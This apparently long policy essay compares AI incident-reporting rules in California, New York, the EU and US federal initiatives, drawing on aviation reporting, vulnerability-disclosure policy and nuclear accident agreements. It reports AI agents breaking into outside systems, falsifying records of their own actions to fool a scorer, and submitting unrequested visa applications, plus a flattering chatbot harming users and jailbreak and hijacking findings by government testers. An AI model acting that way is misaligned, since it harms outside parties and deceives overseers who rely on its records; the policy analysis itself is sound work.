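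The remaining category is deception, which must be aimed at the developer's own "controls or monitoring". The Medicare agent got around the portal's controls, not its developer's. The agents that attacked Hugging Face come closer to qualifying, because some of them experimented with falsifying the records of their own actions. OpenAI was testing their hacking skills, so the exception for tests designed to provoke deception probably wouldn't apply. But the agents were trying to fool an automated scorer, and it is uncertain whether a scorer counts as part of the developer's controls or monitoring. It is also uncertain whether such small experiments show a materially greater catastrophic risk. Both points are just as uncertain under New York's wording.

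The EU Code requires signatories to report a serious cybersecurity breach involving their model within five days, and the Hugging Face attack fits that description well. But the Act's list of harms does not mention cybersecurity breaches, so a company could argue that an intrusion with little damage falls outside Article 55. It is also unclear how far the reporting duty covers a model that the developer has never released, although the Code commits signatories to tracking incidents throughout a model's life.

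### Harm spread thinly over millions of users

The American laws, for example, would not require a report about the flattering version of GPT-4o even if it had seriously injured thousands of people. Flattery isn't help with a weapon, an autonomous crime or an escape from control, and the injuries would not come from a single incident.

The EU's definition is much better suited to this harm, because serious harm to one person is enough and the Code includes mental health. But it is hard to prove that a chatbot caused the harm. Suppose a chatbot has 500 million weekly users, and one in 100,000 of them has a mental-health crisis in any given week whatever the chatbot does. That makes 5,000 people. An update that raises the rate by 10% causes 500 more crises a week, but the chance that it caused any one of the 5,500 cases is only 500 ÷ 5,500, or about 9%.

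Under the Code, a developer must report a harm if it thinks a causal link to its model is reasonably likely. It could assess each case honestly, find the link unlikely every time, and so never report an update that was harming 500 people a week. A duty to report changes in the overall rate of harm would catch this, provided the developer measured that rate.

| Situation | California | New York | EU |
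|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreak with no known misuse | No | No | No incident report, but perhaps an updated risk report |
| Agent enters an outside system during testing | Only if it also deceived its developer (uncertain) | The same (uncertain) | Probably, if the breach was serious (uncertain) |
| Harm spread thinly over millions | No | No | Only for a serious case that the developer can link to the model |

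California's yearly review of the law may not correct these gaps. The California Department of Technology invites public comments on its *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* page, but SB 53 directs the department to reconsider only the definitions of which models and developers are covered, not the definition of a critical safety incident.

### Bills in Congress

No federal law requires these reports. *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity* (PYMNTS, 2026) describes a House bill of 25 June 2026, apparently the AI Incident Reporting Act, that would require developers of the most advanced models to report dangerous capabilities.

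A broader bill, the FRONTIER Act, followed on 23 July. It would give developers duties that vary with their size, including independent audits and incident reports, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). It would also let the commerce secretary suspend or restrict a company's development work if it posed an "imminent catastrophic risk" (WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026)). In the Fable case, the Commerce Department had to stretch export rules to get a similar result.

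Neither bill had reached the House floor by mid-September. The FRONTIER Act was waiting for a hearing, which its sponsor, Jay Obernolte, hoped to get in November (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). OpenAI supports the bill's audits but has not endorsed the rest (CBS News, *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*).

The bill would replace state safety laws, including California's and New York's, with federal rules. California can already accept a report made under federal rules in place of a state report, provided those rules are at least substantially equivalent to its own. The law firm Davis Polk describes a similar option in New York.

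### The White House accord and the Super Intelligence Force

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the heads of leading AI companies signed a voluntary accord. The companies agreed to work with independent auditors and to keep their systems from hacking or entering other systems in unintended ways, according to Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force*. On 3 December the White House announced dates for carrying out the accord, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. Each company is to hire an external auditor by 31 December and aims to have a board committee review compliance by 31 January 2027. None of the steps CNA lists requires companies to report incidents to the government.

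That job went to the Super Intelligence Force, a task force that Trump announced on 4 October (his administration now calls AI "super intelligence"). Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it. The task force has 120 days to make recommendations and must review the existing ways of reporting breaches and hacks, according to LBC's *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force' to oversee AI policy*.

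Within days, without waiting for its own review, the task force told developers to disclose incidents immediately. This came after Anthropic reported that a model under test had submitted 20 incomplete visa applications to a live government website. The task force warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated" (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). It called reporting a national security duty, but UA.News' *US requires AI companies to report incidents*, relaying Axios, found no mention of how officials would check compliance or punish companies that didn't report. The demand isn't a law, though it may carry weight with companies that remember the Fable order.

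At its first formal meeting, in mid-October, the task force assigned Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, to design a reporting process. Clayton has said that mandatory reports are under consideration (MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’*). On 12 November, Michael described progress on national reporting standards (CNA's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks*).

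The most detailed federal text so far is *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training*, which NIST, NSA and CISA published on 16 October 2026. Its ten voluntary practices include coordinating with affected parties and notifying the government. The agencies define a "control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise the limits its operator set. Hoefer points out that this definition includes incidents that affect nobody outside the company.

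This definition covers the agent that enters an outside system, which the California and New York laws mostly do not. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* lists unauthorised payments and messages to outsiders among the agencies' other examples. The definition excludes jailbreaks, because an action an attacker directs is not "uninstructed". It would also exclude the flattering chatbot, which broke no limit on its task.

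The agencies also want developers to share near misses, which they define as events that created a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of a control incident without becoming one. The messages that OpenAI's agents left each other in May 2026 would probably have qualified as a near miss.

### Candour or the legal minimum?

A compulsory report can be very short. California requires the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, whether it involved internal use of the model, and "a short and plain statement" of what happened. Morrison Foerster lists the same four items for New York. A company could report an incident accurately but with little sign of urgency, as OpenAI did in its email to Services Australia.

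Fear of lawsuits gives companies a reason to keep their reports brief. Hoefer writes that a frank report could be as useful to a plaintiff or prosecutor as to anyone trying to prevent a repeat. SB 53 keeps reports from journalists and competitors who file public-records requests, but it doesn't stop the attorney general from using a report against the company that filed it, or a court from ordering the company to give a copy to someone suing it. According to *Governor Hochul Signs Cutting-Edge AI Legislation* (Berman and Oberfield, 2025), companies in New York can qualify their liability by separating what they controlled from what third parties did. That may make them more willing to file, but it also encourages careful wording.

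A defensive developer is perhaps more likely to file no report than one with few details. California's fourth category depends on whether deception shows a "materially increased" risk, and the developer is the first to judge that. If it decides that the deception does not, the state may never learn of it.

Some parts of SB 53 discourage companies from hiding incidents. The law bans materially false statements about catastrophic risk, although a report can be vague without being false. It also protects employees who manage the risk of critical incidents if they tell the authorities about a serious danger or a violation, so a company that hides an incident may be reported by its own staff.

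The EU is better placed than California to get details. The Code calls for signatories to report the chain of events, the cause and any related pattern, including near misses, and the Commission can demand documents from a company that sends too little. SB 53 gives California's emergency office no comparable power to ask follow-up questions. These rules haven't been tested much, so this comparison is based on their texts.

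Federal officials have been inconsistent about punishment. Shorouk News' *توصية أمريكية لشركات الذكاء الاصطناعي على الإبلاغ عن حوادث الأمن السيبراني*, relaying Bloomberg, reported in November that the task force had urged agencies to limit liability for cyber incidents for 12 months so that AI companies would report them. Geller, in *White House task force says companies deserve liability relief for AI-fueled cyberattacks*, describes relief for companies when AI overwhelms their defences, and says the policy would protect Hugging Face but not OpenAI.

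That same month the Justice Department announced a group to organise its civil and criminal AI cases (National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force*). Two senators have proposed making companies criminally liable when their AI agents hack something (Dickinson Wright's *It Wasn’t Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026)). In late 2026, a developer deciding how much to write down could not know which approach would prevail.

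### How pilots report their own mistakes

American aviation has had a partial answer to this problem since the 1970s. On 1 December 1974 a TWA airliner approaching Washington hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people aboard. The crew had misunderstood an instruction and descended too early. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake and narrowly missed the same mountain. United warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA.

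The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates pilots, set up a reporting programme in 1975. Pilots were reluctant to confess to the agency that could suspend their licences, so in 1976 NASA, which has no power over them, took over receiving the reports. Under the resulting Aviation Safety Reporting System, a pilot, air traffic controller or mechanic describes what went wrong, and NASA's analysts may call with questions. The analysts then remove the names, return the identifying part of the form to the sender as proof of filing, and add the account to a public database.

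The protection is real but narrow. The FAA doesn't use the reports to punish people, except in cases of accidents and crimes. If it learns of a violation from another source, it can still record the violation against the pilot, but it waives the fine or suspension if

- the violation was inadvertent,
- it involved no crime or accident and did not show that the pilot was unqualified,
- the FAA has not found the pilot in violation during the previous five years, and
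- the pilot sent the report within ten days.

NASA has received about two million reports, roughly 100,000 in a typical recent year, and says it has never revealed a reporter's identity. It alerts the FAA and others when reports point to a hazard, such as a confusing chart or two similar-sounding runway instructions. NASA cautions that the reports cannot be used to measure how often a problem occurs, because reporting is voluntary. No one can say how many crashes the system has prevented, because flying became safer for many other reasons over the same decades.

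### Why AI developers may behave differently

A pilot risks a licence and a livelihood, and the waiver removes much of that risk. An AI company faces lawsuits, several regulators, and customers who may leave, so a promise from one agency covers only a small part of its risk. Pilots also have a strong personal interest in the next crew avoiding the same mistake, because they are on board the aircraft themselves, while a developer that shares a lesson may mostly be helping its competitors.

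Anonymity is also harder to protect because only a few companies build the most advanced models, whereas one report among 100,000 is difficult to trace. If California's first summary mentioned hundreds of agents attacking a site where developers share models, readers would still recognise OpenAI with its name removed. The state could describe incidents too vaguely for anyone to recognise them, but other developers would then learn little.

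The waiver would also exclude some of the most important cases, because it covers only inadvertent errors. In June, OpenAI's staff saw agents misusing the shared software store and advised that the test could continue. That could have been an honest misjudgement or a decision to accept the risk, and a company's lawyers would want to keep such a dispute out of a report.

The individual engineer is probably the closest equivalent to a pilot. A confidential channel, run by a body with no power to punish, could have let staff give people outside OpenAI an early warning about its agents. SB 53's protections would not have covered such a warning well, because they apply only to employees who manage the risk of critical incidents and who reasonably believe there is a serious danger or a violation.

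The aviation system requires reports of accidents, which official investigators examine, and protects people who admit to smaller mistakes. AI law could likewise require reports of events that harm outsiders and provide a protected channel for reporting near misses. The federal agencies' plan does not yet have an equivalent of NASA, which collects aviation's reports of smaller mistakes but does not regulate aviation. Reports of near misses would go to NIST, the NSA and CISA, and NIST is part of the Commerce Department, which issued the Fable 5 order.

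## When a government knows of the flaw: repair it or keep it

The National Security Agency (NSA), one of the three agencies that would receive developers' reports of near misses, also breaks into foreign computer systems to gather intelligence. Software flaws that nobody else knows about are among its best ways to do this. When the agency finds one, it can tell the maker, who can then patch it for everyone, or it can keep the flaw secret and use it. A jailbreak gives officials a similar choice, but the public rules were written for ordinary software.

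### How American agencies decide

Since 2010 the US government has handled such cases through the Vulnerabilities Equities Process (VEP), where "equities" means the competing interests of different agencies. Its public charter, the White House's *Vulnerabilities Equities Policy and Process for the United States Government* (2017), covers flaws that are newly discovered and not publicly known. It favours telling the maker unless there is "a demonstrable overriding interest" in using the flaw for purposes such as intelligence or law enforcement.

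An agency that finds a flaw notifies the NSA, which administers the process. Other agencies then have five business days to claim an interest. A review board decides the case. Its members come from the Departments of Defense, Homeland Security, Justice, State, Treasury, Energy and Commerce, the CIA, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) and the White House budget office. The board looks for consensus and votes if it can't reach one. If it decides to disclose the flaw, the maker should normally be told within seven business days. If it decides to keep the flaw secret, it reviews that decision every year.

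| Interest | What the board asks |
|---|---|
| Defence | How widely do people use the product? How likely is someone else to find the flaw, and how much harm could they do? Will the maker repair it, and will users install the patch? |
| Intelligence, law enforcement and operations | How useful is the flaw against important targets? Is there another way to get the same result? |
| Business | How would industry react if it learned that the government had known? |
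| Foreign relations | How would other countries react? |

The charter assigns no weights to these questions, so two boards could reach opposite decisions from the same answers. Instead of simply telling the maker or keeping quiet, the board can also share advice on protection without revealing the flaw, limit how agencies use the flaw, warn allied governments in secret, or inform the maker indirectly.

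Some flaws never reach the board because an agency's agreement with a foreign government or a private supplier may forbid it to disclose what it has learned. In 2016 the FBI paid an outside party to unlock an iPhone used by one of the attackers in a mass shooting in San Bernardino, California, and said it could not submit the method for review because it had not bought the technical details. The charter also exempts flaws found in security research that the finder intends to disclose quickly, which is sensible because nobody is proposing to keep those flaws secret.

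Critics have little data to judge the results by. According to ODNI's *FY23 VEP Annual Report Unclassified Appendix*, agencies disclosed 39 flaws in fiscal year 2023, ten of them after reconsidering cases from earlier years. The number they kept is secret, so outsiders can't tell what share of the total was disclosed. ODNI also could not report how many of the 39 the makers had patched, because the intelligence agencies do not track this. Zetter Zero Day's *U.S. Government Disclosed 39 Zero-Day Vulnerabilities in 2023, Per First-Ever Report* points out that Congress had required the patch count, and that ODNI should have published such an appendix for every year since 2018.

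The process is also only a policy, which a president can change without Congress, and the agency that administers it is a heavy user of the flaws under discussion. Jason Healey and Michael Daniel argue in *After the Flood* (2026) that the process has to change because AI is about to uncover a large number of new flaws. Daniel oversaw the process as President Obama's cybersecurity coordinator, so he has no obvious reason to exaggerate its faults.

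### What EternalBlue cost

The NSA tool EternalBlue exploited a flaw in Microsoft Windows. Former officials told *The Washington Post* that the agency had used it for more than five years. A group calling itself the Shadow Brokers obtained it with other NSA tools and published it in April 2017. In May the WannaCry attack used it to lock computers in about 150 countries and forced British hospitals to cancel thousands of appointments. NotPetya followed in June, and the White House later put the damage at around $10 billion.

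Microsoft had released a patch in March, reportedly after the NSA warned it that others had obtained the tool. Many victims had not installed the patch, so the NSA's secrecy was not the only cause. But an earlier warning would have given them years to update instead of two months. It is not public whether the agency ever submitted the flaw to the VEP. Dark Reading's *White House Releases New Charter for Using, Disclosing Security Vulnerabilities* (2017) recounts how the government published the charter that November, after the leak had led technology experts to demand more openness.

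### China's two-day rule

The VEP governs what agencies do with flaws they already know about, whereas China requires companies to tell the government about flaws in their products. Its rules on vulnerabilities in "network products", which include hardware and software, took effect on 1 September 2021. A maker that learns of a flaw must report it within two days, usually before it has a patch, to a database run by the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology. The report must describe the affected versions, the technical nature of the flaw and the harm it could do.

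The two-day duty applies to makers. Independent researchers are only encouraged to report to the ministry. However, they may not normally publish a flaw before the maker has a remedy, and they may not give unpublished details to any foreign organisation except the maker.

The industry ministry passes reports to the police ministry and to CNCERT/CC, China's national centre for responding to cyberattacks. *Sleight of Hand*, a 2023 Atlantic Council study by Dakota Cary and Kristin Del Rosso, found that the sharing arrangements also reach an office of the Ministry of State Security, China's main civilian intelligence agency. In 2022 Microsoft wrote that Chinese state hackers had increased their use of previously unknown flaws, and that the increase probably reflected the first full year of the new rules. This circumstantial evidence shows that Chinese intelligence probably has access to the reports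 and a motive to use them, but no public evidence traces a particular company's report to a particular attack. The reports could also help China protect its own networks.

### The Log4Shell dispute

Log4Shell was a flaw in Log4j, free software that a vast number of programs use to record events. On 24 November 2021 Chen Zhaojun, a security engineer at Alibaba Cloud, reported it privately to the Apache Software Foundation, the American nonprofit whose volunteers maintain Log4j. They began repairing it. On 9 December details of the attack became public, and attackers around the world started using it. The Chinese ministry said it had learned of the flaw that day from another organisation.

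Later that month Chinese media reported that the ministry had suspended Alibaba Cloud for six months as a partner in its threat-sharing platform because the company had not reported the flaw promptly. Alibaba Cloud said its engineer had followed normal industry practice by telling the maintainers and it had not at first realised how serious the flaw was.

The complaint was that Chen's employer, Alibaba, had not also told the ministry. The rules allowed Chen to tell Apache, which made Log4j, though people often describe the penalty as punishment for telling foreigners first. The two-day duty may not have applied, because Alibaba did not make Log4j, but the company may have owed a report for any of its own products that contained the program. Alibaba lost a partnership and was not fined, so the ministry may have been enforcing the terms of the partnership instead.

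If Alibaba had told the ministry within two days of Chen's message, the ministry would have learned of the flaw, one of the most dangerous in years, 13 days before the public did. China could have used that time to protect its own networks or to break into other countries'. Chinese companies that remember the case now have a strong reason to report early, even when the maker is foreign and has no patch. A private report from China to a foreign maintainer may therefore not stay private, even if the finder follows all the practices of coordinated disclosure.

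### What British and American testers found in AI models

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) look for flaws in AI models with the developers' permission. Their best-documented findings are from 2025.

That July, CAISI tested ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that operates a computer on the user's behalf. CAISI found two new software vulnerabilities and at first thought other protections made them useless to an attacker. Then it combined them with an attack that hijacks the AI agent. The combination worked about half the time and could have let an attacker control the computer the agent was using and impersonate the user on websites where they were logged in. CAISI reported the problem to OpenAI at once. According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), the company fixed it within one business day.

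AISI spent May to August 2025 attacking OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse. OpenAI gave it unreleased versions of the safeguards, models with some protections removed, and the reasoning of the models that monitor conversations. AISI sent OpenAI more than a dozen detailed reports. OpenAI responded to some by changing the product, and to others by changing how it enforced its rules or training its classifiers further. The two teams met roughly weekly, and AISI tested each new version. By the end, developing a universal jailbreak required sophisticated techniques and set off so many warnings that OpenAI would probably have banned an ordinary user before they finished. OpenAI did not say how long individual repairs took.

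Both institutes also tested the classifiers that protect Claude. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes several weaknesses, including hidden instructions that made the classifiers give wrong results and ways of disguising harmful requests. Anthropic patched the weakness to hidden instructions. It redesigned part of its defences in response to one universal jailbreak, because blocking only that technique would have left similar ones usable. The testers had generated another universal jailbreak automatically, and Anthropic was still using it to improve its safeguards when it published the account. Anthropic gave no repair times either.

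The one-day fix is a poor guide to how long jailbreaks take to repair. The ChatGPT Agent attack depended on ordinary software bugs, and fixing them stopped it. Fixing the other findings took repeated rounds of training and testing.

Almost everything the public knows about these tests comes from posts the two companies published on 12 September 2025. UK AISI's *How we’re working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* describes the arrangement in a few paragraphs and refers readers to those posts for the findings. CAISI's statement, published by its parent body NIST, does the same. This protects the methods but lets the tested company choose which failures to describe. AISI is more open about research that does not concern one company's product. In February 2026 it published an automated method for finding jailbreaks, and CNAS's *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026) says that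 method has made jailbreaks easier to find again.

AISI says its work is meant to help developers and to give governments a better understanding of AI's risks. It does not explain in its statement who else in government sees a finding, or whether an intelligence agency could ask it to delay telling the developer. There is no public sign that either institute has held back a jailbreak.

Developers give AISI access voluntarily and can withdraw it. In September 2026 Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 to selected American organisations without giving AISI access first, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*. AISI could still find flaws later, but too late for Anthropic to change the safeguards before launch.

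### Does the June 2026 clearing house cover jailbreaks?

The executive order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), created a government clearing house for vulnerabilities in software, but not for flaws in AI models. Section 2(d) gave the Treasury secretary 30 days to form this "AI cybersecurity clearinghouse" with the NSA, the cybersecurity agency CISA and other officials. AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure take part voluntarily. The clearing house is supposed to coordinate the search for "software vulnerabilities", confirm them, and help distribute patches in order of priority. The "AI" in its name refers to using AI to find these vulnerabilities, and the word "jailbreak" does not appear in the order.

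The White House (2026) launched the clearing house in July under the name Gold Eagle. According to the law firm Wiley's *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* (2026), Gold Eagle checks reports of flaws found with AI, removes duplicates and discloses the flaws through VINCE, the platform that CERT/CC's parent institute runs for coordinated disclosure. Geller (2026) reports in *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* that experts consider the government's promises for Gold Eagle overblown but think it could help organisations decide what to patch first.

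An ordinary bug in an AI product would still qualify. Gold Eagle could have handled the two software vulnerabilities in ChatGPT Agent, though probably not the hijacking technique that made them dangerous. A prompt that makes a chatbot explain how to build a weapon would not qualify on a natural reading, because the fault is in what the model has learned and there is no patch to distribute. Anthropic's promises to notify officials of significant jailbreaks and to join the clearing house are therefore separate commitments. The order doesn't say who should receive jailbreak reports instead.

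Section 3 of the order gives officials another way to learn of jailbreaks. It calls for agencies to design a voluntary arrangement under which developers let the government use their most capable models for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get them. The NSA's director decides which models qualify, based on their hacking abilities. The arrangement is to include protections for the developer's secrets and limits on how officials use the model. The order sets no rule on whether officials who find a jailbreak during that period must tell the developer.

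### Three jailbreaks under the equities criteria

It is unclear whether the VEP covers jailbreaks. Its charter defines a vulnerability as a weakness in an information system, which might include a model, but excludes the misuse of a product's existing features. Officials could argue that a jailbreak is such misuse. The board's criteria still help in thinking about three invented cases. In each, an agency has found a universal jailbreak that gives real help with hacking and biological weapons.

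Suppose the model is closed and its developer is American. Millions of Americans use it, and other people could find the same jailbreak. Keeping the jailbreak secret would gain the government little, because officials who want the model's full abilities can ask for a version without safeguards, as both institutes did. The jailbreak might still help an agency interfere with criminals or foreign spies who run AI agents on the model. But if developers learned that officials had kept a jailbreak secret, they might end the voluntary access through which the government finds most of these flaws. So the agency should tell the developer within a day.

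If the model is closed and comes from a rival state, the flaw's intelligence value could be much higher. The rival's officials may use the model in their work, and a technique that gets past its safeguards might also make it reveal information or follow false instructions. Telling the developer would give up that opportunity and show how good the agency's testers are. If the developer is Chinese and the two-day rule applies to jailbreaks, which is unclear, Chinese officials would also receive the technique almost immediately and could try it on American models.

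These are good reasons to repair domestic models first, and perhaps to describe the weakness to the rival developer in general terms, but not to say nothing. A terrorist can use a foreign chatbot to plan an attack in any country, so a jailbreak that helps with biological weapons also endangers the government that keeps it secret. The answer would change if the jailbreak only made the rival's model discuss subjects that the rival's government censors, because repairing it would make no one safer, though the rival might call it a flaw.

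The third model is open-weight, and companies and agencies everywhere run copies of it. According to Aspen Digital's *Beyond Model Restrictions*, open-weight models now process most of the text in commercial AI use, and their makers cannot monitor how people use them. The same jailbreak may also work on other makers' models. Cisco tested open-weight models from companies including Alibaba, Meta and Mistral and found all of them susceptible to attacks spread over several messages, according to ITPro's *Some of the most popular open weight AI models show ‘profound susceptibility’*.

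An agency gains almost nothing by keeping this jailbreak secret to get harmful answers, because it can download the model and train the safeguards away. It might want the jailbreak for hijacking an enemy's AI agents, but it could still mostly do that after a warning, since existing copies of the model would not change. The defensive benefit of a warning is limited for the same reason. Under the charter's middle option, which fits well here, the agency could give the companies that host the model a classifier that blocks the technique, and tell the model's makers enough to improve the next version, without publishing the method.

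### Partial repairs and rediscovery

A rough calculation shows how the decision depends on the quality of the repair and on the chance that someone else finds the flaw. Let

- *V* be the yearly value to the government of using the flaw,
- *H* be the yearly harm if hostile users get it and nobody repairs it,
- *r* be the chance that they get it during the year,
- *m* be the share of successful uses that a repair prevents, and
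- *c* be the fixed cost of telling the developer, such as the risk of a leak.

A repair reduces the expected harm by *m* × *r* × *H*. It also reduces the government's own use of the flaw by the same share, which costs *m* × *V*. Telling the developer is better when

*m* × (*r* × *H* − *V*) > *c*

which is the same as

*r* > (*V* + *c*/*m*) ÷ *H*

With invented values of 10 for *V*, 100 for *H* and 4 for *c*, the chance of rediscovery has to exceed the following levels:

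| Share of successful uses the repair prevents | Yearly chance of rediscovery above which telling is better |
|---|---|
| 90% (a patch that most users install) | 14% |
| 30% (a partial repair to a closed model) | 23% |
| 5% (an open-weight model with many old copies) | 90% |

A weak repair therefore makes keeping the flaw look better, but only because telling the developer has a fixed cost. Without that cost, the threshold would be 10% in every row, since a repair that does little for the public also takes little from the government.

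Two 2017 studies of software flaws gave estimates on either side of the first threshold. The RAND Corporation estimated that outsiders found about 6% of a set of secret flaws each year, while Trey Herr, Bruce Schneier and Christopher Morris put the figure for publicly reported flaws at 15% to 20%. Even at 6% a year, outsiders would find about 27% of flaws within five years, which is how long the NSA reportedly used EternalBlue.

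Rediscovery has probably become more common since then. The Decoder's *AI turns patches into working exploits in 30 minutes* describes how Himanshu Anand, a security researcher, reported a serious flaw in an online shop in April 2026 and learned that he was the eleventh person to do so in six weeks. In another case from the article, a researcher had agreed to a five-day embargo on a Linux flaw, but others found and published the same kind of flaw within hours. Anand chose his examples to make a point, so they don't establish a rate, but a 6% yearly chance of rediscovery now looks too low for any flaw that AI tools can find.

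There is no yearly rediscovery rate for jailbreaks. CNAS reports that AISI found a universal jailbreak in GPT-5.5 in six hours. AISI also found a jailbreak of Fable 5 within hours and took days to extend it to longer tasks, though CNAS does not call that one universal. AISI has more skill and better access than most attackers, but attackers have months to search. A rediscovery rate above 23% a year seems likely for a popular closed model, which would favour telling the developer even if it can only partly repair the flaw.

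The calculation probably makes secrecy look better than it is. A partial repair stops unskilled attackers more often than it stops a patient intelligence agency, so the government would lose less from a repair than the formula implies. The harm could also be far larger than 100. If *H* were 1,000, as it might be for help with a pandemic weapon, the threshold in the open-weight case would fall from 90% to 9%.

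### Should AI have its own process?

CNAS wants CAISI and the NSA to run a standing process for handling jailbreaks. They would meet model developers every month to judge whether attackers or defenders had the advantage. When someone reported a jailbreak, they would reproduce it, try it on other companies' models, rate it, share the result within the government and decide what to publish. The rating would depend on how many kinds of request the jailbreak works on, whether it survives long conversations and tasks, how dangerous the answers are, and how many people could obtain it. The government's response could then range from a repair to identity checks on users or, in the worst cases, suspension of the model.

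One reason for a separate process is that the VEP's questions fit flaws that a single maker can patch. A jailbreak may require warning several developers at once and deciding what to do while the repair is incomplete. The VEP's board also has no member from the health department, which would have much to contribute on a jailbreak that helps someone make a pathogen. The VEP's timetable allows five business days to claim an interest and seven more to tell the maker, which is reasonable for a flaw that may stay secret for years but too long for one that testers can find in an afternoon.

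But the ChatGPT Agent case shows that software and model flaws can be combined in a single attack. With two processes, an agency that wanted to keep such an attack could submit it to whichever board was more likely to agree. A second process could also repeat the main fault of the first by deciding in secret and publishing almost nothing. The NSA's role in the CNAS plan is a particular concern because the agency would receive jailbreaks from companies and also have uses for them. CNAS does not propose that officials keep jailbreaks, but its plan has no rule against it.

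Governments could arguably also skip deliberation in most cases. CAISI told OpenAI about its findings immediately, without any public sign of a debate, and the fix took a day. A formal review might have slowed the process and made secrecy seem a normal option.

Changing the existing process seems to offer most of the benefits of a separate one. The charter could state that it covers jailbreaks and require agencies to tell domestic developers about them within 24 hours. The board would then review only the cases in which an agency wanted an exception, with CAISI and the health department present. CAISI could still do the technical work that CNAS describes, including tests on other companies' models, without the NSA as joint host. Each year the government would publish how many jailbreaks it had reported, how many it had kept, and how many developers had repaired, a figure ODNI could not give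 for software.

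## Safety information shared between rivals before AI

A government that finds a jailbreak in a rival state's model may protect its own people by warning the rival, but this also helps a competitor. Nuclear powers faced the same problem. During the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to tell each other about certain accidents, and both later joined a convention on reactor accidents. The United States also told the Soviet Union how to put locks on nuclear weapons.

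### The 1971 agreement on accidents

In the arms talks of the early 1970s, American and Soviet negotiators worried that one side might mistake the other's accident for an attack. They signed an agreement in Washington on 30 September 1971, and it took effect the same day. The text, in the U.S. Department of State's *Agreement on Measures to Reduce the Risk of Outbreak of Nuclear War* (1971), requires each side to notify the other immediately of

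- an accidental, unauthorised or unexplained incident that might detonate a nuclear weapon, and
- unidentified objects on its missile-warning systems, or signs of interference with those systems.

Both duties apply only if the event could create a risk of nuclear war. Each side must also announce in advance any missile launch that will go beyond its territory in the other's direction. Urgent messages go mainly through the hotline between the two governments.

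Neither side has to explain the cause of an accident, describe the weapon or admit inspectors. If they disagree about compliance, the agreement provides only for consultations. Each side could check the launch notices with its own radars and satellites, but it had no similar way to detect an accident that the other side hid.

The two sides used the launch notices enough to want more of them. Earlier agreements had required notice of only some long-range missile launches, so the U.S. Department of State's *Agreement on Notifications of ICBM and SLBM Launches* (1988) extended the duty. A clear example of a notice about an accident is harder to find. The best candidate is the Soviet warning about the submarine K-219, which was carrying about 30 nuclear warheads when leaking fuel caused an explosion in a missile tube near Bermuda on 3 October 1986. Mikhail Gorbachev, the Soviet leader, told President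 Reagan about the fire two hours before the Soviet news agency reported it, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *News In Brief*. He gave assurances that there was no danger of a nuclear explosion, an accidental launch or radioactive contamination.

If those assurances were right, the 1971 agreement probably did not require the message. Soviet leaders had other reasons to send it. The National Security Archive (2016), which published the record of their discussion, concludes that Gorbachev had learned from the secrecy over the Chernobyl disaster that April, and that both sides wanted a good atmosphere for a summit a few days later. Some of his colleagues feared the Americans would salvage the wreck and learn from its design, but the head of the navy told them the design was too old to interest anyone.

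Sharing went less well in an earlier case. On 9 November 1979, American warning screens showed a huge Soviet missile attack because data from a training exercise had got into the live system. Washington seems not to have told Moscow promptly, and the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, complained to President Carter after the press reported the alarm. This kind of error could start a war by accident, but the United States had little wish to announce its own mistake. American officials could also have argued that the agreement covered only real objects.

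### The convention adopted after Chernobyl

The Chernobyl reactor exploded on 26 April 1986. The Soviet government said nothing in public until the evening of 28 April, after workers at a Swedish power station had detected the fallout. Five months later, states adopted a convention on early notification, which took effect that October and now has 136 parties, according to the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident (Early Notification Convention)*.

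The convention covers accidents at reactors, waste sites and other civilian or military facilities that release radioactive material, or are likely to, if the release could cross a border and matter for another state's safety. The state responsible must notify affected states "forthwith", either directly or through the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear body. It must then promptly send whatever it knows about

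- the time, place and nature of the accident,
- the cause, "assumed or established", and how the accident is likely to develop,
- the material released and the weather that will carry it, and
- the protective measures it has taken or planned.

Under the *1986 Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident* (Centre for International Law, 1986), a country that reports an accident adds to its report as it learns more, so early reports are expected to be incomplete. In the case of Australia's Medicare portal, by contrast, OpenAI waited 29 days before reporting, partly to finish checking its facts.

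A state can keep reactor designs and security arrangements to itself unless they are relevant to the release, and it can send information in confidence. Nuclear weapons are not on the list of covered activities, but states may report weapons accidents voluntarily, and the five recognised nuclear powers said they would.

The convention provides no inspectors to look for unreported accidents. A dispute can go to arbitration or the International Court of Justice, but a state may opt out of both when it joins. Other states can check for themselves by measuring radiation. Laboratories in 22 European countries, for example, informally exchange readings of traces of radioactive material in the air.

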